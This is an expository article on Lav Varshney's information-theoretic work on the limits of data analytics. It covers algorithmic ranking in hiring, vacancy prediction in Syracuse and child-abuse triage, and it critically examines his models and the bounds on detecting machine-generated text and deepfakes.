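# Lav Varshney on the fundamental limits of data analytics in sociotechnical systems

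## 2010–2014: the ranking systems that raised the question

A sociotechnical system is a set of people, institutions and machines whose results depend on all of them, such as a personnel department with its recruiting software or a city government with its housing records. Data analytics is the software in such a system that uses data to describe, predict or recommend, often by machine learning. Since the early 2010s, the information theorist Lav R. Varshney has studied how well that software could possibly perform, given that people have limited time to act on its output. He uses the term "fundamental limit" for the best performance that any design could reach under stated assumptions.

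Varshney studied at Cornell and earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He worked at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, joined the faculty of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and was also a principal research scientist at Salesforce. In 2022–23 he was a White House Fellow on the staff of the US National Security Council, where he contributed to AI policy. Since 2025 he has been the first director of Stony Brook University's AI Innovation Institute, according to the university's *Varshney Named Inaugural Director of Stony Brook AI Innovation Institute* (2025). *Engineering safety in machine learning* is by a different researcher, Kush R. Varshney of IBM.

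### Limits on engines and channels

The oldest example of a fundamental limit comes from steam engines. In 1824 Sadi Carnot published a study of how much work an engine could get out of its fuel, and whether some substance other than steam would do better. The ceiling turned out to depend on two temperatures only: that of the heat source and that of the cold surroundings into which the engine sheds its waste heat. With both measured from absolute zero, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

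efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature).

An engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin (227 and 27 degrees Celsius) can therefore convert at most 40 per cent of its heat into work. If it now converts 30 per cent, its owner knows that a redesign could add at most a third more work at those temperatures.

The proof does not depend on how the engine works inside. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) presents it in the form Rudolf Clausius gave it in 1850. Suppose a machine turned 100 joules of heat into 50 joules of work, while a reversible engine, one that can run backwards as a heat pump, produced 40 joules from the same heat between the same two temperatures. If 40 of the 50 joules were used to run the reversible engine backwards, it would return the full 100 joules to the hot side. The remaining 10 joules of work would come entirely from the cold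 side, and the two machines could keep producing work this way forever. That would be a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible, so the better engine cannot exist.

Claude Shannon did something similar for communication in 1948. For a channel of bandwidth B (in hertz) whose random noise follows the usual bell curve, and in which the signal is S/N times as powerful as the noise, the highest rate of reliable transmission is

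C = B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second.

A line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry at most about 29,900 bits per second. At any rate below that limit, some code can make errors as rare as the user likes, but no code can do so above it. The formula for the limit does not include the line's material, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the same limit to the memory buses and network links inside AI hardware.

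A limit of this kind changes how engineers judge their progress. In *Building the Future of AI*, a talk on OpenAI's forum, Varshney (2026) contrasted being ten times better than the last product with coming within 0.0045 decibels of Shannon's limit. That gap is about a tenth of one per cent in signal power, so almost no further improvement is possible. He also values limit theorems because they show which resources matter and which hardly do. Carnot's limit, for example, depends on the temperatures but not on the choice of working fluid.

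The limit holds only for the task as the theorist defined it. Shannon's task was to reproduce in one place the symbols chosen in another, and he said their meaning was outside the engineering problem. *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026) argues that systems designed around the purpose of a message could get by with far less traffic. If so, Shannon's theorem would still be true, but it would be the wrong standard for some uses. Anyone who applies the method to hiring or housing also has to choose the right task.

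### Treating an algorithm as a noisy channel

Shannon could ignore the hardware because he described a channel only by a table of probabilities, which mathematicians call a stochastic kernel. For each symbol that goes in, the table gives the probability of each symbol that might come out. A copper wire and a glass fibre that each garble one bit in a hundred at random have the same table, so every conclusion about one holds for the other.

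Varshney (2016), in *Fundamental Limits of Data Analytics in Sociotechnical Systems*, proposed treating algorithms the same way, as "noisy black boxes". By then there were too many machine-learning methods, which he called a zoo, for an analyst to compare one by one. The analyst needs to know only a box's kernel, meaning how often it gives each answer in each true situation. The analyst can then connect the box to others in a block diagram, including one for the person who reads the output, and use probability theory to calculate the performance of the whole chain.

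He complained that machine learning researchers mostly stopped at the first box. They reported accuracy (the share of predictions that are right), precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that are flagged). An executive or a mayor wants to know about practical results instead, which Varshney listed by quoting the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff: "dollars saved, lives preserved, time conserved, effort reduced".

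An invented city of 1,000 houses, 50 of which will fall vacant next year, illustrates the difference. A program flags 80 per cent of those 50 (40 houses) and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the rest (95 houses). These two percentages are its kernel. Its recall is 80 per cent, its precision about 30 per cent and its accuracy 89.5 per cent. A useless program that never flags anything has a higher accuracy, at 95 per cent.

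To decide whether to buy the program, the mayor needs to know what her staff would do with the list, as well as the three figures. Inspectors who visit all 135 flagged houses will find 40 that are about to empty, while 135 random visits would find about seven. If she can pay for only 30 visits, inspectors can expect to find nine such houses using the list, compared with one or two at random. The program is worth its price only if the city can help the owners of houses caught early and saves enough by doing so.

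Before anyone writes code, an analyst can assume a kernel, calculate what a perfect one would achieve, and tell the mayor the most she could gain. Varshney meant the approach to be useful to people deciding whether an algorithm is worth developing.

A single pair of error rates does not show where the errors fall. The 95 sound houses might be spread over the whole city or crowded into one district, and the kernel would look the same unless the analyst built districts into it. The kernel also has to stay fixed, but landlords and job applicants, unlike noise on a wire, may behave differently once they know that a score is in use. Varshney did address a different objection, that users cannot interpret black boxes. He replied that this objection concerns algorithms nobody can understand, whereas the designer of the larger system understands a noisy box exactly, at a suitable level of abstraction.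 That is a fair answer for the designer, but it does little to help an applicant who wants to know why she was ranked last.

### Ranking job applicants

Varshney came to these ideas through applied work. In *Engineering for problems of excess* (2014), he argued that engineers had spent past centuries tackling scarcity of food, power or means of communication, and that their success had produced problems of excess, such as obesity, climate change and information overload. People's behaviour is central to all of these, so a purely technical solution is not enough. The three systems he later gave as examples all dealt with overload. More cases arrived than people could examine, and an algorithm ranked them.

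Large companies in fast-growing markets were receiving tens of thousands of job applications a month. In *Efficient multifaceted screening of job applicants*, Mehta, Pimplikar, Varshney and two colleagues (2013) described a system that used a large organisation's personnel databases to rank applicants on several measures, including their likely quality and their likelihood of accepting an offer and of staying for the long term. One of the ranking programs matched keywords. The others learned from past hiring actions, using examples sorted into two classes, to score members of the better class above the rest. The system then merged the rankings into one list, which recruiters could filter through an interactive portal. The same five people applied for a patent, *Multifaceted Candidate Screening*, on a method that weights each dimension of a job separately.

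Mehta and colleagues found, using several years of the company's data, that the system led to more hires from fewer interviews. They also reported that it could use information available before hiring to identify people who later left quickly. The company, which they describe as a large globally integrated enterprise, put the system into use.

The work reports more hires per interview, a measure that a personnel director would recognise, rather than the usual accuracy. But a company's past records can show how long its recruits stayed, not how the people it turned away would have done. A program trained on past decisions may also learn the recruiters' habits as well as their judgement. A trial in which some recruiters used the ranked list and others did not would separate habit from judgement.

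### Predicting vacant houses in Syracuse

Syracuse, in upstate New York, had lost jobs and residents for decades, and by Varshney's account about 5 per cent of its houses were abandoned. Empty houses attract drug crime and arson, and can harm neighbouring properties. In the autumn of 2011 the city won a grant from IBM's Smarter Cities Challenge, a philanthropic programme that lent out the company's experts. The US housing department's *Smarter Cities Challenge* (2014) values each grant at about $400,000. According to Route Fifty's *4 U.S. locales win smart city consulting* (2014), a team of six IBM executives studied each city's problem for months, spent three weeks there and delivered a formal report some weeks later.

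Much of the work was combining records that city departments had kept separately. A city official told Innovation Trail, a regional news site, that staff had seen little connection between their data and other departments', although a missed property-tax payment can be an early sign of foreclosure and then abandonment. *Filling Vacancies*, an article in the local newspaper The Stand, mentioned data ranging from crime to rubbish collection.

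In *Predictive analytics can facilitate proactive property vacancy policies for cities* (2014), Appel, Botti, Varshney and colleagues combined building features with demographic, economic and city-activity data to estimate the risk of future vacancy for each property and neighbourhood. They used a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees. They reported high accuracy and presented the work as a demonstration of feasibility. *Predictive modeling of surveyed conditions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, took their study as its starting point.

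In the 2016 paper, Varshney claimed that the system led to New York State's first land banks and enabled Syracuse to reclaim nearly 4,000 vacant properties and restore the tax base by as much as $11 million over eight years. A land bank is a public body that takes over derelict or tax-delinquent property to sell, repair or demolish it.

Other records do not support the figure of 4,000 properties already reclaimed. HUD's 2014 account gives "nearly 2,000". *More than $200,000 billed to delinquent properties this year*, a later article in The Stand, reported that the Syracuse land bank had received 1,949 properties since it began, sold 1,033 of them, and demolished 404 structures. According to the New York Land Bank Association, all the land banks in the state together acquired just over 5,000 properties in about a decade. Syracuse also did not have 4,000 empty houses to reclaim. Brasuell (2019),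 in *Number of Vacant Properties Declining in Syracuse*, reported that officials estimated 1,886 vacant residential properties in 2015 and about 400 fewer four years later. The figure of 4,000 may include empty lots, or properties that the land bank might one day take over.

The $11 million was a projection, since eight years had not passed between the grant and the paper. It has held up better. The Stand gives an estimate of $1.6 million a year in taxes from properties the land bank had sold, which would come to $12.8 million over eight years. But the land bank also has its own costs, with budgeted appropriations of about $6.6 million for 2016 alone, according to an audit by the New York State Comptroller.

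It is harder to say how much of this was due to the algorithm. Land banks in New York rest on a state law, and according to a New York State Senate document, the city's mayor, Stephanie Miner, had argued for it because such bodies had already worked across the country. When the state approved the Syracuse land bank in May 2012, it also approved four others upstate, as WRVO's *Syracuse "land bank" faces tall order* (2012) reported, and a model of vacancy in Syracuse cannot explain those. HUD makes the more modest and more plausible claim that the city used the model to direct its land bank's work. Even then, the results depended on what people did after reading the list. The Comptroller's auditors found that the land bank did not always check promptly whether buyers were carrying out the renovations they had promised.

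Varshney did not make a comparison with the four other places, although they too had new land banks. Without that comparison, the sales and tax receipts show that the whole effort achieved something, but not whether the land bank would have chosen much the same houses anyway from its list of 3,300 tax-delinquent properties.

### Prioritising reports of child abuse

The third system is the least documented. Williams, Gifford and Varshney presented it in 2012 at the National Conference on Child Abuse and Neglect, and Varshney's later paper describes it in a few lines. It used reports of abuse in the Capital Region of New York, around Albany, to predict how severe each case was, so that child protective services could decide which to investigate first. Varshney gives no measured results for it and does not claim that an agency adopted it.

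Some help of this kind is needed. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), who studied a separate, later system, noted that fully checking the case histories of everyone named in a single call could take hours.

The Albany work added queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. If an office can investigate five cases a day and twenty reports are waiting, a severe case ranked third gets a visit on the first day. The same case, misjudged and ranked eighteenth, waits until the fourth day. A prediction error thus does harm by causing a delay, whose length depends on the number of investigators as well as the quality of the program. Here too, the training labels matter a good deal. If they come from an agency's own findings, the program learns which reports the agency considered serious, which can differ from what happened to the child.

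### Evidence that the theory helped

Varshney writes that he used the stochastic approach to help executives decide to build the hiring system and to help Syracuse officials decide to go ahead with theirs. Before anyone had developed the analytics, he showed them the trade-offs it could achieve, and he found this "quite powerful". On that basis he judged the approach successful, at least for these two cases.

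His evidence is what he calls "personal experience". He devised the theory himself, wrote the account some years after the events, and had no comparison group of executives or officials who decided without the theory. He says he first presented the ideas publicly in 2013 and 2014, after the Syracuse grant, though he may well have sketched them for officials earlier. The experience still matters to his wider case, because the abstract of his talk *Engineering Theory for Emerging Tech Strategy and Policy* (2025) lists the work with Syracuse beside that at the White House.

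Both decisions he reports were to build. A fundamental limit should be at least as useful when it shows that even a perfect algorithm would save too little to justify the expense, but he describes no executive or official who looked at the curves and decided against the project.

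## 2016: a model of algorithms that rank and people who choose

In the hiring, housing and child-protection systems, a program ranked cases and a person worked through them. *Fundamental Limits of Data Analytics in Sociotechnical Systems* models this arrangement mathematically, using hiring as its example.

### Scores, a sorted list and a cutoff

The model starts with n job applicants. Each has a true quality X, and a lower X is better. A recruiter can learn an applicant's X only by spending time on an interview or a close reading of the file. The program has no access to X. It gives each applicant a score Y, a noisy version of X, and sorts the list by Y, lowest first. The recruiter works down the list from the top, accepting each applicant whose X is at or below a cutoff θ, and stops after accepting m people.

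The result has a cost, c, which is the expected number of applicants she screens, and a quality, q, which is the average X of the people she accepts. A stricter cutoff improves q but also raises c, so each ranking program has a curve of possible results.

The program ranks applicants by Y, but the recruiter cares about X. If five applicants have true qualities 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a noisy program might list them in the order 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. Statisticians call the sorted scores "order statistics" and the true qualities that go with them "concomitants". Here the first concomitant is 2, the true quality of the applicant with the best score. The theory of concomitants gives the distribution of true quality at each place in the list, and therefore the chance that the person in that place will pass the cutoff.

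If the order is random, every applicant passes with probability F(θ), the share of all applicants at or below the cutoff. The recruiter then expects to screen

c = m ÷ F(θ)

people, and q is the average X of everyone who would pass. If the ranking is perfect, the first m people all pass, so c = m. Suppose X is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that it works like a percentile and 0.05 means the edge of the best 5 per cent. The average quality under a perfect ranking is then m/2n.

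The published formulas contain some slips. The paper shows the concomitants in ascending order, which is true only of a perfect ranking. It also requires θn < m, but the recruiter can fill her quota only if acceptable applicants outnumber the places, which means m < θn when quality is evenly spread. The formula for q adds up the X values without dividing by m, and the formula for quality under a random order omits division by F(θ). With evenly spread quality and a cutoff of 0.5, the second formula gives 0.125 instead of 0.25, the average of the numbers from 0 to 0.5. The paper also gives m/2n as a general result, but it holds only for evenly spread quality.

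### An example with 10,000 applicants

Varshney ran a simulation with 10,000 applicants and 1,000 places, in which lower quality scores are better. If quality is evenly spread and the cutoff is 0.5, half the applicants are acceptable. A recruiter with a randomly ordered list screens about 2,000 people to fill the places, and the people she selects have an average score of 0.25. With a perfectly ordered list, she screens 1,000 and the average is 0.05.

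For programs between these extremes, he used a Clayton copula. A copula is a formula for how two percentiles go together. Here it gives the share of applicants who are both in the best x by true quality and in the best y by score:

F(x, y) = (x^−α + y^−α − 1)^(−1/α).

When the coupling α is close to zero, the score carries almost no information about quality, and as α grows, the ranking approaches perfection.

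The paper shows the simulated results only as a graph. The calculation that follows is not in the paper, but it uses the same model and assumes a pool large enough for chance to average out. Let α = 1, and suppose the recruiter has gone through the top fraction t of the list. The acceptable people she has met, as a share of the whole pool, are

F(0.5, t) = 1 ÷ (2 + 1/t − 1) = t ÷ (1 + t).

She stops when this share reaches 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.1. That happens at t = 1/9, after about 1,111 people. To find their average quality, note that F(x, 1/9) = x ÷ (1 + 8x). Integration by parts then gives

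q = [0.5 × 0.1 − ∫ x ÷ (1 + 8x) dx] ÷ 0.1, with the integral running from 0 to 0.5.

The integral equals 0.0625 − (ln 5)/64, or about 0.0374, so q is about 0.126.

With α = 1, this program puts two randomly chosen applicants in the right order only two times out of three, yet it achieves 89 per cent of the possible saving in screening and 62 per cent of the possible gain in quality. Doubling α to 2 would raise the share of correctly ordered pairs to three in four. The recruiter would screen only about 96 fewer people, but average quality would improve from 0.126 to 0.083. A company may therefore have good reason to pay for the better program if it wants better recruits, but little reason if it mainly wants to save its recruiters' time.

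These figures depend heavily on the choice of copula. The Clayton copula favours the program because it links score and quality most strongly at the top of the list, where the recruiter looks. Flipping the copula gives a program that is best at recognising the worst applicants. This program orders just as many pairs correctly, but the recruiter has to screen 1,367 people, and their average quality is 0.226, hardly better than with no ranking.

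| Ranking | People screened | Average quality (lower is better) | Share of possible saving in screening | Share of possible gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 2,000 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| Mirrored Clayton, α = 1 | 1,367 | 0.226 | 63% | 12% |
| Clayton, α = 1 | 1,111 | 0.126 | 89% | 62% |
| Clayton, α = 2 | 1,015 | 0.083 | 98% | 83% |
| Perfect ranking | 1,000 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |

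Almost everyone at the very top of the Clayton list is acceptable, compared with three in four at the top of the mirrored list. A real program could produce either kind of list. Software that looks for missing qualifications, for example, may be good at finding hopeless applications but poor at distinguishing a competent applicant from an outstanding one.

### The theorem and its corollary

According to the paper's Theorem 1, if the joint distribution of X and Y belongs to a family indexed by α, the trade-off between cost and quality can be computed for each α and θ. The theorem does not give a formula for it. The proof supplies the distribution of true quality at each single place in the list, but where the recruiter stops depends on many places together. The paper omits the step that would fill this gap, though a mathematician can supply it because the true qualities are independent of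 one another once the scores are fixed. Varshney wrote that he was preparing detailed derivations and closed-form expressions with Kaiqing Zhang and Aditya Vempaty, but no such paper seems to have appeared.

Varshney took the noisy black box from Shannon, but the mathematics comes from order statistics, not the coding theorems. Unlike Shannon's limit on a channel, the lower bound of m on screening costs is nearly self-evident, since nobody can accept 1,000 people after looking at fewer than 1,000. A more informative limit would be the highest α that any program could reach from a CV alone. The paper notes that even the best possible ranking function makes errors, because a CV leaves quality uncertain, but it treats α as given and does not calculate its maximum.

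Corollary 1 connects α to training data. Machine learning theorists have results on "sample complexity", the number of labelled examples a program needs to reach a given accuracy. For rankings, they often measure accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) defines this as the probability that a randomly chosen applicant who meets the standard ranks ahead of a randomly chosen applicant who does not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

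Varshney plotted AUC against α for several cutoffs. An executive could in principle use the number of past cases on file to find an AUC, the AUC to find α, and α to find the number of interviews saved. He presented this as a way to answer "How Big is Big?" in terms of social importance. He gave no general formula for the connection and left that, too, to forthcoming work.

The connection works only if the analyst already knows the shape of the copula. In the example above, the Clayton program with α = 1 has an AUC of 3.5 − 4 ln 2, or about 0.73. The mirrored program has the same AUC at that cutoff, but the recruiter who uses it screens 256 more people and gets much weaker recruits. A buyer who knows only the AUC cannot tell the two programs apart. She would need to test how many people near the top of the list are acceptable.

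### How people use a ranked list

The recruiter in the model judges every applicant correctly, so the program's mistakes waste her time but never lead her to hire someone below standard. Varshney suggested extending the model to recruiters who make mistakes, perhaps more often as they tire. Later experiments suggest that the order of the list also affects recruiters' judgement.

Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, asked 142 crowdworkers to choose one or three candidates from lists of ten or twenty. For some jobs, the researchers made all the candidates about equally suitable. If the order of these lists had made no difference, half the places would have gone to people in the bottom half, but only 31 per cent did. Varshney's recruiter would have found everyone acceptable and taken the first one or three, choosing nobody from the bottom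 half. The participants' choices fell between these two patterns. Part of their preference for the top may reflect small differences in the ratings that the researchers used to order the candidates.

The errors were also systematic. Among candidates with non-European names, the participants shortlisted 18 per cent of those with European employers and schools, but 12 per cent of those whose experience and education were abroad. The researchers had designed the two groups to be equally fit, although the second group's profiles also used less familiar wording. A recruiter with this habit would undo some of the benefit of an accurate ranking, and the model does not account for such habits.

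Fabris and colleagues also interviewed 12 people with recruiting experience as they worked through a list of candidates. Most read from the top down, as the model assumes. But some remembered a strong candidate and compared later ones with that person, switching if they found someone better. A recruiter who does this has a moving cutoff and may read the whole list before choosing. The ranking would then save much less time than the model predicts.

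The data that train a ranking program may not measure quality at all. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters contact suitable people for employers. Jobindex does not know whom the employers eventually hire. It trained its ranking program on whether candidates replied positively or negatively to recruiters, and about 71 per cent of those contacted never replied. Someone's interest in a job is useful to know, but it differs from how well they would do it. An analyst who estimated α from such data would measure how closely the score follows people's replies.

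The list may also change what recruiters do next. At Jobindex, they could look at the program's suggestions or go straight to their own search. Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters who looked at the suggestions first had a more gender-balanced set of candidates in their own searches. The recruiters chose which jobs to view suggestions for, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of jobs.

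Varshney wrote that the better the algorithm, the more sociotechnical value it has. This follows in his model because the recruiter's only other information is the truth about each person she screens. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) analyses an employer who must choose one person from a noisy ranking. She can't see the candidates' true quality, but she knows which of them already have jobs. Good candidates are more likely to be employed, and employed candidates are less likely to accept. With a poor ranking, the employer may look down the list for someone without a job. As the ranking improves, she has less reason to look far and may take the person at the top, who is more likely to have a job already. An unemployed candidate may then lose an interview that would have meant more to them than to the employed candidate.

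Varshney's model also assumes that the applicants' qualities are independent of one another. This is reasonable for people who apply separately, but not for houses, because one vacancy can lead to others. The value of saving a house therefore depends on which others the city saves, and scoring each house separately cannot account for this.

### Abstraction traps

Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues raised a broader objection in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They identified five "traps" that computer scientists fall into when working on social problems because they like to hide details behind clean boundaries. One is drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, leaving out people and institutions that determine the result. Another is moving a design from one social setting to another without accounting for the differences. Selbst and colleagues also warned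 that a new technology can change the behaviour and values of the people around it.

Varshney avoids the first of these better than most, since his block diagram includes the person who reads the list and he measures the results of the whole process. The second is more of a problem. After setting out the model for hiring, he writes that "mapping to other problems should be clear". But a child protection office, unlike a recruiter who has filled her quota, cannot ignore the remaining reports once it has found m severe cases. How long each child waits is what matters there, and neither c nor q in the model measures that.

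In his 2026 talk, Varshney accepted that abstraction traps exist and credited social scientists with investigating them, though he did not name Selbst and colleagues. He then described "the opposite abstraction trap", in which policymakers abstract the technology away. Economists, for instance, may treat production as a function that turns labour and capital into output without looking at the engineering. He argued that a technology does more than change the balance between labour and capital, and that people who have learned to consider the social side must still consider the technical side.

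The warning to policymakers is fair, but it does not answer the objection to the 2016 model. The model leaves out both how applicants react to being ranked and a technical difference between programs. Because it reduces a program to a single number, α, it does not distinguish a program that recognises the best applicants from one that recognises the worst.

### Better predictions or more staff

An executive using Varshney's model takes the number of places as fixed and asks how much a better ranking would save. She might do more good by spending the money on more places instead of a better ranking. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compared the two options for programmes such as tutoring or vaccination, which help most of the people they reach.

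He defined the "prediction-access ratio" as the benefit from a small increase in the number of people served, divided by the benefit from a small improvement in prediction. When the benefit to each person follows a linear model with bell-curve variation, and the programme can serve only a few per cent of the population, the ratio is roughly

√(share of variation explained) ÷ (share of people served).

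Suppose a tutoring programme has places for 2 per cent of pupils, and its predictions explain 4 per cent of the variation in how much pupils would benefit. The ratio is about 0.2 ÷ 0.02, or 10, and Perdomo's theorem guarantees at least a quarter of that, or 2.5. At a ratio of 10, adding places is the better investment unless it costs more than ten times as much as an equal increase in the square root of the variation explained. The result did not surprise him as much as it might have, because serving two people who would both benefit is usually better than searching for the one who would benefit more. He limited it to cases in which the service does people good, the planner knows the costs, and the statistical model is right. The result does not apply to child protection, because an investigation for child abuse can harm a family.

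In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) studied agencies trying to find the people in greatest need, which is closer to what Syracuse was doing with its houses. They found that better prediction helps most when the agency knows almost nothing, and when its predictions are nearly perfect and it can examine just as many people as are in need. Most real programmes fall between these cases, where an agency usually finds more of those people by increasing its capacity than by an equal increase in the share of variation its predictions explain.

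They tested this on German records covering 274,515 jobseekers. About 15 per cent of these people's periods of unemployment lasted more than a year. Their program explained only 15 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. An employment office that used it to select a tenth of jobseekers for attention would find 28 per cent of the long-term cases, and one that selected a quarter would find 56 per cent. To find three quarters, the office would have to examine around 40 per cent of jobseekers. A much simpler program, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper, found between 1 and 8 per cent fewer of the people at risk. An office could make up that difference by examining somewhat more people, and its caseworkers could understand the rules.

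In Varshney's model, a moderate program similarly achieves most of the saving in screening costs, but only if its errors fall in the right part of the list. More recent work also questions whether every case needs to be ranked or examined. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) derives a rule for dividing a budget between examining people and helping them directly. The boundary between the two groups depends only on the cost of an examination relative to the cost of the help. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites a study of Wisconsin schools in which an early-warning system could deliver much of its value without predicting individual pupils' risk.

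## 2019–2020: how reliably can machine-made images and text be detected?

In the 2016 model, the analyst had to assume how good the program was. Varshney next tried to calculate this for the problem of telling genuine images and text from machine-made ones. By 2019 language models could write coherent paragraphs, and he had helped build one of them, Salesforce's CTRL. Critics feared that people would use such models to produce fake news, misleading reviews and hate speech, a concern he also discussed in a 2019 essay on pretrained models. In *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) asked how often even the best possible detector would be wrong.

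### A test between two distributions

They described genuine text by a probability distribution P, which gives the chance of each sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a language model's output by another distribution, Q. A detector receives n tokens and classifies them as coming from P or Q. A false alarm is genuine text classified as machine-made, and a miss is the reverse. The rates of these two errors make up the detector's stochastic kernel.

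Any detector can miss less by accusing more people. Statisticians therefore hold the false-alarm rate fixed, at 1 per cent for instance, and ask how low the miss rate can go. The answer depends on the relative entropy between P and Q, a measure of how far apart they are:

D = Σ P(x) ln[P(x) ÷ Q(x)], summed over all tokens x.

Suppose people choose "while" and "whereas" equally often, and a program picks "whereas" 60 per cent of the time. For each choice, D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the program also chose the two words equally often, D would be zero.

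The best detector compares the probability of the whole text under P with its probability under Q. If tokens are independent, each token of a genuine text adds D, on average, to the logarithm of that ratio, so a genuine text of n tokens is typically about e^(nD) times as probable under P as under Q. Machine-made text rarely looks like this. All the sequences with so high a ratio have a total probability of at most 1 under P, and therefore at most e^(−nD) under Q. A detector that accepts only these sequences as genuine has

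miss rate ≈ exp(−nD).

D is the error exponent, the rate at which the chance of a miss falls as the text gets longer. By Stein's lemma, a classical theorem, no detector with a fixed false-alarm rate can make that chance fall faster.

What Varshney and colleagues added was a link to figures that developers of language models already publish. Cross-entropy, H(P,Q), is the average of −ln Q per token over genuine text, and it is high when a model gives low probability to what people really wrote. Perplexity is e raised to that power. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts about as well as someone guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. The language has an unpredictability of its own, the entropy H(P), and no model's cross-entropy can be lower. The gap between the two is the relative entropy:

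D = H(P,Q) − H(P).

Developers had used perplexity because low values seemed to correlate with good writing. In this analysis, perplexity determines how fast a detector's miss rate falls, and a model with lower perplexity is harder to detect.

A model whose perplexity is about 5 per cent above the lowest possible has D = 0.05 nats per token. Ignoring constants, the miss rate falls to 1 per cent when nD = ln 100, or about 4.6, which takes about 92 tokens. If a better model lowers D to 0.005, reaching the same miss rate takes about 921 tokens.

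The constants matter at these lengths. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) derives the number of tokens a detector needs if its scores follow a bell curve. If tokens are independent and the curves for human and machine text are equally wide, the formula gives about 10.8 ÷ D tokens for 1 per cent false alarms and 1 per cent misses, or about 216 tokens at D = 0.05 and 2,165 at D = 0.005. In practice, nobody knows H(P) exactly, so published perplexities show how much D differs between two models, but not what it is for either.

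Varshney and colleagues also wanted a result that would cover future models. They considered the best possible Markov model, which predicts each token from a fixed number of preceding ones and learns its probabilities from a long training text. An existing theorem limits the share of tokens that would have to change to turn such a model's text into genuine text. To relate that share to D, they needed an inequality they could only conjecture. If the inequality held, it would cap the error exponent and so limit every detector.

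The conjecture cannot be right as printed. It bounds the total relative entropy of a text by a constant times the square of the distance per token. In the "whereas" example, the total grows by 0.02 nats with every choice while the distance stays at 0.1, so a long enough text violates the inequality. Dividing the total by the number of tokens would remove this contradiction, but the corrected version would still need a proof.

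### Fake images and how they spread

A year earlier, *Limits of Deepfake Detection* (Agarwal and Varshney, 2019) had applied the same test to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random noise into realistic pictures. Training adjusts the network to make its pictures as close as possible to real ones. Even the best version's pictures may differ from real ones, and the paper calls the smallest distance the design allows OPT.

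One way to measure the distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For an image of n independent pixels and a fixed false-alarm rate, the best detector's miss rate is then at most about

exp(−2n × OPT²).

With a million pixels and OPT = 0.01, this is e^(−200), which is practically zero. With OPT = 0.001 it is about 14 per cent, and with OPT = 0.0001 it is 98 per cent.

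The formula gives an upper bound on the error, so it guarantees that fakes are detectable when OPT is large but gives almost no information when OPT is tiny. The last figure therefore does not mean that detectors would miss 98 per cent of such fakes. A proof that detection is impossible would need a lower bound on the error. Another weak point of the guarantee is that Agarwal and Varshney use the same distribution for the whole images in the GAN's training and for the single pixels in the test. A distance of 0.01 between whole images does not imply a distance of 0.01 between pixels, and a picture is only one sample from the distribution of whole images, however many pixels it has.

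They then connected the detector's error to its effect on society. In a standard model of epidemics, a disease spreads widely if the probability of transmission, β, divided by the probability of recovery is above a threshold λ that depends on the network of contacts. Agarwal and Varshney treated a deepfake as the infection and its detection as the recovery. A fake stays local if

β ÷ (1 − probability of error) ≤ λ.

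If β is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.25, the detector must be right at least 80 per cent of the time. For a million-pixel image, their bounds guarantee this accuracy if OPT is at least about 0.0018. If β rises to 0.3, even a perfect detector cannot contain the fake, and a platform would have to slow sharing instead.

This is the kind of calculation Varshney had wanted for the mayor and the executive. But it assumes that people stop sharing a picture once they learn it is fake, and it leaves out the harm done when a detector suppresses genuine pictures.

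### Problems with the assumptions

Both papers treat tokens or pixels as independent and justify this by saying that it makes the test easier than it is in reality. The assumption can also make the test harder, so the result is not in general a bound on what detectors can do with real text, as this justification implies. For example, a novel and a copy with all its words shuffled have exactly the same word frequencies. A detector that treats words as independent finds D = 0 and can never tell them apart, but any reader can within a line or two.

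Dependence between words can make machine-made text easier to detect. If genuine text strictly alternates between two words and a program picks each word by tossing a fair coin, both sources use each word half the time. But the program produces ten alternating words only once in 512 attempts on average, so a detector that checks the order will rarely miss. Dependence can also make detection harder. If both sources repeated every word ten times, 1,000 words would contain only as much evidence as 100 words without the repetition.

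The formula still holds if D is measured per token in context, which accounts for word order. Varshney and colleagues mention this more general version, and developers already normally measure cross-entropy in context.

The best detector also has to know Q. A teacher does not know which program a student may have used, or with what prompt, as Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024) note in *Detecting AI-Generated Text*. Programs often choose only from the most probable words at each step. People sometimes write a word outside that set, so D is infinite for the restricted program, though the perplexity of the unrestricted model does not show this. If the detector knew the program, its settings and the prompt, one such word would be enough to show that the program did not write the text.

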